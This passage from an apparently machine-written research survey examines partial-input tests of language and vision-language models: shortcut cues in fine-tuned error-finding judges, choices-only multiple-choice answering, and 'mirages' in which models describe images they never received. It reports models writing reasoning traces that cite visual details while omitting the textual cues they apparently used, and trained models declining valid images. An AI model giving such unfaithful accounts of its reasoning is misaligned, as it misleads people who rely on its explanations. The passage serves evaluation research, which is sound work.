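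The choice of added text also matters. The generic sentence lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 13.2 points with the first seed but by only 1.3 with the second, less than Claude Sonnet 5's 2.6-point drop. The second model lost 30.9 points with the task-related text, so a tester who tried only the generic sentence on it would have wrongly concluded that it had not learned the shortcut. Xu and Gao recorded only the judges' answers. Measuring confidence in the correct step before and after each change might have revealed the dependence even where the answer stayed the same.

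Deleting the reasoning is a much less informative test. It lowered GPT-4.1's score to 15.1% and the fine-tuned judges' scores to between 8.4% and 15.8%, but it removes the evidence for the error along with both cues, so a judge that reasons well and a judge that takes a shortcut should both do badly.

A wording cue is harder to move than a position cue, so Xu and Gao paraphrased the reasoning at the faulty step instead. This made no detectable difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or the second-seed fine-tuned models. But the one-step classifier still found the error in 273 of the 285 paraphrased runs, so most of the wording cue remained, and the result is weak evidence that the judges don't use that cue.

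*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that adding some cues to an otherwise unchanged run changes the errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributes to that run. The result for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 therefore does not mean that prompted judges resist cues in general.

### Following a cue and depending on it

If a judge simply picked the last step with reasoning, its answer should move to step 30 along with the reasoning. Xu and Gao measure this with a cue-following rate. Let f(X) be the judge's answer for run X, c(X) the step the cue points to, and τ(X) the same run after the cue has moved. The rate is

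F = Pr[f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) | f(X) = c(X) and c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X)].

The condition after the bar limits F to runs in which the judge originally chose the cue's step and the edit moved the cue. F is the share of these runs in which the judge's answer moves to the cue's new step. In the run with the missing book, the cue moves from step 8 to step 30, so the judge has followed the cue if its answer changes from 8 to 30, but not if it changes to 25.

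The fine-tuned judges rarely followed the cue. The highest rate was 8.4% (26 of 310 answers), for the first-seed Qwen2.5-1.5B. The second-seed version, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 all had a rate of zero. By this measure alone, the second-seed Qwen2.5-1.5B appears as free of the shortcut as GPT-4.1, even though only 1 of its 309 correct answers at the old position stayed there.

The wrong answers help to explain this. Whenever a fine-tuned judge lost a correct answer, it chose a step after the error instead. The second-seed Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 309 answers and chose step 29 for 175 of them. In its training data, the reasoning always stopped before step 30, the last step, so the model may have learned to look for a step with reasoning followed by one without, and never to answer 30. When reasoning fills the whole log, no such step exists, and 29 is the latest remaining choice. This explanation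 is a guess, but a model that worked this way would depend entirely on where the reasoning stops and still have a following rate of zero.

Qwen3-8B made different errors with the generic sentence. It lost 41 answers with one seed and 4 with the other. All 45 moved to the step immediately after the error, where the original reasoning ended and the repeated sentence began. The judge was still following the old boundary, but the formula misses this because it counts only answers that move to step 30.

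A high following rate is therefore strong evidence of a shortcut, but a low one shows only that the judge doesn't use the cue in the way the tester assumed. This is why Xu and Gao also report the loss of accuracy, which can be measured without assuming which answers the judge will switch to.

Image recognition research has a similar problem. A common test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and records which of the two objects the network names. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that this test shows which cue the network follows when the two conflict, but not how much it relies on each in ordinary recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead measures how much accuracy falls when one cue is suppressed.

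### Accuracy where the cue fails

Residual accuracy is a judge's accuracy on the examples that a partial-input predictor gets wrong. The 72.7% that Gururangan and colleagues' best model scored on Hard SNLI examples is a residual accuracy, for instance. It requires no edits, but it ignores the examples that the predictor gets right and the judge gets wrong. Xu and Gao therefore also report gains, G, the share of all examples that only the judge gets right, and losses, L, the share that only the predictor gets right. Examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so

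judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L

residual accuracy = G / (1 − predictor's accuracy).

They compared GPT-4.1 with a different predictor on each of three sets of runs. For ALFAgent, the predictor is the rule that picks the last step with reasoning. For AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures, it is a classifier that scores one step at a time. For DVD, an agent that searches video clips, it always picks the final step. The table gives numbers of runs:

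| Runs | Both right | Only GPT-4.1 right | Only predictor right | Neither right | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFAgent | 183 | 0 | 127 | 1 | 0% (0 of 1) |
| AFTraj | 36 | 46 | 46 | 35 | 56.8% (46 of 81) |
| DVD | 84 | 27 | 39 | 18 | 60.0% (27 of 45) |

GPT-4.1 and the classifier are both 50.3% accurate on AFTraj, but they mostly succeed on different runs. The classifier is more accurate on injected failures (65.7% against 48.1%) and much less accurate on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). This is consistent with injection leaving traces in the wording, although the two kinds of failure also come from different kinds of task.

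On DVD, GPT-4.1 has a residual accuracy of 60.0%, but it loses more runs than it gains and ends up 7.1 points behind a predictor that always gives the same answer. These losses don't show that it ignores the log, because a judge that looks for the error without using its position will miss some errors at the end.

ALFAgent has almost no runs on which to measure residual accuracy. The rule fails on only one run, the one without any reasoning. The one-step classifier fails on none, so residual accuracy is undefined against the classifier. The published counts imply that all four fine-tuned judges got the rule's one failed run right. Their residual accuracy against the rule is therefore 100%, even though they lost between 31 and 99 points when the cue was moved. At one failure in 311 runs, it would take about 30,000 runs to collect the roughly 100 failures needed for a 10-point margin of error.

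A near-perfect cue causes the same shortage in training. Ko and colleagues repaired their model by combining its predictions during training with those of a simple predictor given only the position of the sentence that held the answer. Learning that position then helped BERT little in training, and its F1 score on later answers rose from 12.1 to 79.8. This worked because BERT still had to find the right words within the sentence. In ALFAgent, the last step with reasoning is the whole answer, so a judge trained this way would have almost nothing left to learn. Filling in the missing reasoning before training would be a better remedy, though the wording cue would remain.

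## Large prompted models with the question or the image removed

A large general-purpose model can attempt a task without being fine-tuned on it, so a tester doesn't have to train a separate partial-input model. The tester gives the same model each example with and without the context, then compares the two answers or confidences. Because the model is the same both times, differences in architecture, tuning or random seed can't explain a change in the result. This is often the only practical comparison for closed models, whose makers don't release the weights.

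But a prompted model has not learned from thousands of shortened examples what the target alone reveals about the label. As with blanking a premise, its score without the context also depends on how it handles an unusual request. A capable model may also reconstruct the missing question. Given only the answer choices "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", it can guess that the question was about renewable resources and choose "trees". If adding the real question then doesn't raise its confidence, the model has not necessarily ignored the question.

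### Two prompts in place of two trained models

*Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* adapts PVI to this setting. One prompt, p′, contains a few solved examples followed by the new input. The other, p, lists the same labels with empty inputs. If G[p](y) is the probability that the model G gives the correct label y after prompt p, the in-context PVI is

C(x, y) = log₂ G[p′](y) − log₂ G[p](y).

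The prompts use numbers as labels, so each label is a single token with one probability. To isolate the effect of the context, a tester would put the targets into the second prompt instead of leaving the inputs empty. The difference is then the log ratio between full-input and partial-input confidence.

PVI values depend on which solved examples the prompts contain. Across seven datasets and eight models, the median correlation between PVIs obtained with different solved examples was 0.71, but 22.9% of the correlations were below 0.3. The paper calls the estimates stable because the average PVI did not differ significantly between three sets of solved examples, but the values for individual examples can still differ when the averages are similar. Fine-tuned BERT's values on SNLI were much more consistent between runs.

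Calibration is a bigger problem. On 500 SNLI examples, GPT-3 was 67.0% accurate. Its PVI averaged 2.51 bits when it was right and −4.77 bits when it was wrong, for an overall average of about 0.1 bits, compared with 1.19 for BERT. GPT-3 evidently used much of the information in the sentences, but its confident errors cancelled nearly all of the gain.

The 2.51 bits are suspicious too, because they exceed the 1.58-bit maximum for three equally common labels. When prompted with empty inputs, the model must have given the correct labels a typical probability below 0.18 instead of about a third. This inflates the gain, as an undertrained partial-input model does. The tester should calibrate both prompts on labelled examples before subtracting, and check that neither favours one label.

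### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A tester can read token probabilities from an open model, but a closed model may provide only the number it outputs when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared these two measures on five open models and four question-answering datasets. When measuring the token probability of a model's answer (the geometric mean over the answer's tokens), they kept the answer fixed and changed only the text before it.

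The answer's average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced it. If a tester used a bare question without the context and a fuller instruction with it, the difference in prompts alone could therefore shift confidence by nearly 0.6.

The prompt also changed which answers received higher probabilities. A correct answer outscored a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, so which measure looks better depends on the prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction's wording. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference.

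The effect was much smaller when the models chose among lettered options, except in one model whose calibration still changed a lot. Comparing confidence with and without the context is therefore safest when both prompts have the same instruction and the answer is a single letter or number.

Stated confidence has other weaknesses. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with another raised the stated confidence by 0.114. A small shift in stated confidence could easily come from a change in the answer's wording.

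### Correct, incorrect and irrelevant documents

TriviaQA also comes with documents that contain the answers, so a tester can treat the question as the target and the document as the context. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, gave six small models each question with no document, with the correct one, with a version in which a language model had replaced the answer with a false one, and with a document belonging to another question. The accuracies of three of the models show the pattern:

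| Document | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Correct | 88.8% | 90.6% | 81.5% |
| Incorrect | 35.8% | 40.6% | 30.1% |
| Irrelevant | 57.9% | 72.7% | 29.3% |

The incorrect documents are the clearest evidence that the models use the context. LLaMA 3 answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from memory, but only half as many when given a false document. A model that ignored the document would have scored the same in every row.

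The measured contribution of the correct document depends on the baseline. For LLaMA 3, the correct document adds 18 points compared with no document and 31 compared with an irrelevant one. The 31-point gain overstates what the correct document adds to the question alone, because it includes the drop caused by the irrelevant document.

Liu and colleagues also measured what they call contextual log-likelihood gain:

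log p(correct answer | question, document) − log p(correct answer | question).

This is the same log ratio, computed for a whole answer instead of a label. In the four models tested this way, the correct answer was more probable with the correct document than with the incorrect one for 84.8% of questions. Stated confidence was higher with the correct document for only 20% to 21% of questions.

That contrast exaggerates the weakness of stated confidence. Models often repeat the same round number, and a tie counts as a failure. The log-likelihood calculation is also given the correct answer, whereas the stated number concerns whatever answer the model would give, so high confidence in a false answer is reasonable when the model treats a false document as true. A third measure, which isn't given the correct answer, uses the model's internal activity to estimate how much its output draws on the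 document instead of stored knowledge. It favoured the correct document over the incorrect one for 79.2% of questions.

### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can remove the context by hiding the question and showing only the answer choices. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They tested 12 models, since superseded, on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). All the models scored well above chance from the choices alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

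The models also answered with and without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present (the paper's introduction gives 27), and in 15 when the models saw only the choices. On Super GPQA, a few models scored about as well without the question as with it when they did not reason, and reasoning widened the gap between the two scores. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models use the question rather than exploit the choices.

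A model's choices-only score depends partly on how often it answers at all. Balepur and colleagues told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, and a preliminary check suggested that such drops came mainly from models declining to choose an answer.

To find out how the models succeeded, one author sorted 180 of their written reasoning traces on ARC by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements ("rabbits eat plants, not mice"), looked for what the choices had in common or tried to infer the question, much as students guess when they know part of the material. Models can therefore succeed with only the choices by using knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test,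 which a bag-of-words classifier doesn't have.

When a trace guessed the question, the guess matched the original on ARC 83% of the time if the model's answer was correct and 9% of the time if it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. This fits the idea that the models recover the question and then answer it, but the proportions would also differ sharply if the models chose an answer first and then invented a question to justify it. A model that chose "trees" because it was the odd one out would probably then invent the right question, while a model that chose "aluminum" would invent a question about metals.

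Across the ARC traces, trying to infer the question was not associated with a higher success rate, but guessing it correctly was. The models may sometimes have remembered the question, because ARC has been public since 2018. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, which makes simple recitation unlikely but doesn't rule out vaguer memories.

### How far to trust the reasoning traces

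Balepur and colleagues checked the models' reasoning traces in three ways. The models usually kept the same answer when they added reasoning, so reasoning did not completely change how they answered. GPT-5 identified the model's chosen answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. Finally, the researchers altered the choices in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or inserting "banana" among three scientific purposes, and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

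The last check is the most informative because it changes the input. One would expect the same results from the other two whether the trace was a faithful account of the choice or a justification written after it. The researchers therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence".

Changing the suspected cue provides firmer evidence. In one ARC item, the choices for the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, and the reason given in its trace was that the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. The trace had described the shortcut correctly, at least in this example.

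*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into an automatic test. Three models answer using only the choices and guess the question. The test reports a shortcut only if they choose correctly and the guessed question does not match the original. With GPT-5 as the judge, the test's verdicts agreed with human labels on 82% of items, but the labellers judged only whether the two questions matched. A model can recover the question after taking a shortcut, or fail to recover it after sensibly ruling out false choices, so a mismatch is a reason to inspect an item but does not show how the model solved it.

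### What fine-tuning on the choices adds

A prompted model misses many of the cues that a fine-tuned model can find. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the choices alone. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten choices per question, it scored 41%, compared with 23% when prompted without fine-tuning.

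Other researchers created GoldenSwag by removing many faulty items from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the answer choices alone, scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The cleaned version was therefore easier to solve without the question for a model that had learned what its correct answers look like.

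Answer choices written by language models seem to make it easier to answer without the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four choices to ten. Accuracy with only the choices shown rose from 39% to 41%, even though chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%.

Like Brown and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. The scores describe the dataset, as hypothesis-only scores do for SNLI, so fine-tuning and prompting suit different purposes. Someone who plans to fine-tune on a benchmark needs to know what a model can learn from the choices by fine-tuning. Examining a finished general model requires testing that model, preferably by changing the question so that another choice becomes correct.

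Another option is to remove the choices and let the model write its own answer. Chandak and colleagues then have a second model compare that answer with a reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice scoring had an agreement of 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without the choices.

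### Questions about images that were never sent

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and a tester can treat the image as the context. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted responses that did neither as mirages.

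The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages, meaning they described images they had not been given, more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

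This is a serious fault if an upload fails in a hospital, but it doesn't show that the models ignore images they do receive. To test that, Asadi and colleagues compared accuracy with and without images on six benchmarks. Their "mirage score" is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it averaged 70% to 80% for each of four models. They also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

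The paper's own counts from a later experiment do not fully support this:

| Model | MicroVQA without / with images | MedXpertQA-MM without / with | MMMU-Pro without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% / 61.5% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 47.9% / 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% / 63.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 49.6% / 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% / 68.8% | 37.9% / 77.8% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro was more than twice as accurate with images as without them on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine). It was the most accurate of the three models with images and the least accurate without them.

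The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, such as those about radiology images in the VQA-RAD benchmark, a model that is 75% accurate with images and guesses without them would score about 67%, even though all of its above-chance accuracy comes from the images. Subtracting chance accuracy from both figures first would give a fairer score.

The wording of the image-free prompt also matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the text when it behaves as if an image were present, and answers more cautiously when it is told there is none. They acknowledge that they didn't identify a mechanism, and the instruction might simply have changed how the model answered. In either case, a test that asks for a guess can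 underestimate how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's image-free accuracy, which suggests that it had learned something about particular datasets.

Asadi and colleagues showed how much such patterns can reveal by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions, it beat every vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is a partial-input model in the original sense, and its score shows a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the models that scored below it.

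Without an image, these models often wrote reasoning traces that described visual details that would justify the answer and did not mention the textual cues they may have used. These traces looked no different from those written with an image, so reading a trace cannot establish that a model used the image.

### Removing the questions that models answer without images

To compare models on questions that need the image, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any candidate model answered correctly without it. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the candidates, this removed about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks.

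Models may have guessed the right answer to many of the questions that the procedure removes. If three models each chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions also have a bias like that of Gururangan and colleagues' Hard examples, because every model answered them incorrectly from the text.

Because of this bias, a model that repeated its image-free answers would now score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so apart from some random variation between runs, the images must have changed most of its answers from wrong to right. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, it scored only 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may often have kept the answer suggested by the text, although these questions are probably also harder than average.

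### Looking for mirages in a model's internal activity

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's activations whether it was relying on an image it had received. To get examples of both cases, they labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and as not mirage-like if it instead said that it could not answer.

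They then had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, keeping the image and the meaning the same, and looked for pairs of rewordings that received different labels. On these pairs, a linear classifier given activations from Qwen3-32B-VL predicted the label correctly 61.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the much smaller Ovis2.5-2B, the figure was 72.2%. Classifiers that used the difference between matched examples did better, at 77.4% and 91.8%, but someone checking a single response has no matched example to compare it with.

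The labels are also only a proxy for whether the model used the image. If the text suggests the right answer and the image confirms it, a model that examined the image carefully could give the same response with or without it. The classifier may therefore be detecting questions that are easy to answer from their text, or whose wording invites an answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that some mirages come from textual cues and others from false visual content inside the model, but they leave testing this causally to future work.

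An outside program can prevent many mirages without examining the model. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to check whether the image fits the question, and withhold the answer if it doesn't. Across 14 models, mirage rates were between 57.3% and 75.0% without the program, and the program reduced the rate to 7.5%. But it doesn't show whether a model used an image that does fit.

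### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues try to remove the behaviour by training. They prove that the ordinary loss barely penalises a model for neglecting an image that adds little information. They also point out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model is not trained to handle them.

The method has two stages. The first trains only the projector, which converts image features into input for the language model, to match each question with its own image over four wrong ones. The second pairs each question in turn with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image from a different field. The model learns to answer when it gets the question's own image and to decline otherwise. The training set has 3,000 questions, and the test set has 1,000 others.

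Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten models, some with several random seeds, for 15 configurations in all. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases where it was blank or wrong. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. The averages over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the remaining failures are:

| Image | Response measured | Before | After |
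|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can reject a blank image without reading the question, and it can reject an image from another field almost as easily. To reject the wrong chest X-ray, it has to identify what the X-ray shows. As with swapped premises, rejecting obvious mismatches is weak evidence that a model can detect subtle ones.

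The training also makes models decline some valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of them across the four seeds, and the seeds with the fewest mirages declined the most. The lowest published mirage rate, 2.9%, is not a good target, because the InternVL3-8B run that produced it declined 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the data showed which examples mattered. These runs used only the second stage and a separate set of test questions:

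| Training examples | Mirage rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct images more than doubled the mirage rate, even though it improved accuracy on valid images. This resembles the fall in Flan-T5's attentiveness after fine-tuning, but it does not necessarily mean that the model stopped using images. Simply instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. Fine-tuning on short answers may have had a similar effect by training the model never to decline.

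The second stage seems to produce most of the improvement, since the first stage alone raised Qwen's mirage rate to 72.6%. The second stage uses a simpler contrast between correct and wrong images than the extra loss term Ahmed and colleagues analysed in theory. When they trained with that term as a check, the mirage rate stayed near its original level, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement.

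The measured rates are probably too high, both before and after training, because a language model judged the responses, and people who checked a sample agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts. The improvement did carry over to MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, where the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%.

There is less evidence that the trained models read valid images better. Accuracy on MMStar changed by at most half a point. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what an image shows, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 56.7% after training, well within sampling error. The models learned to check whether an image suits the question, which they could do without relying more on suitable images.
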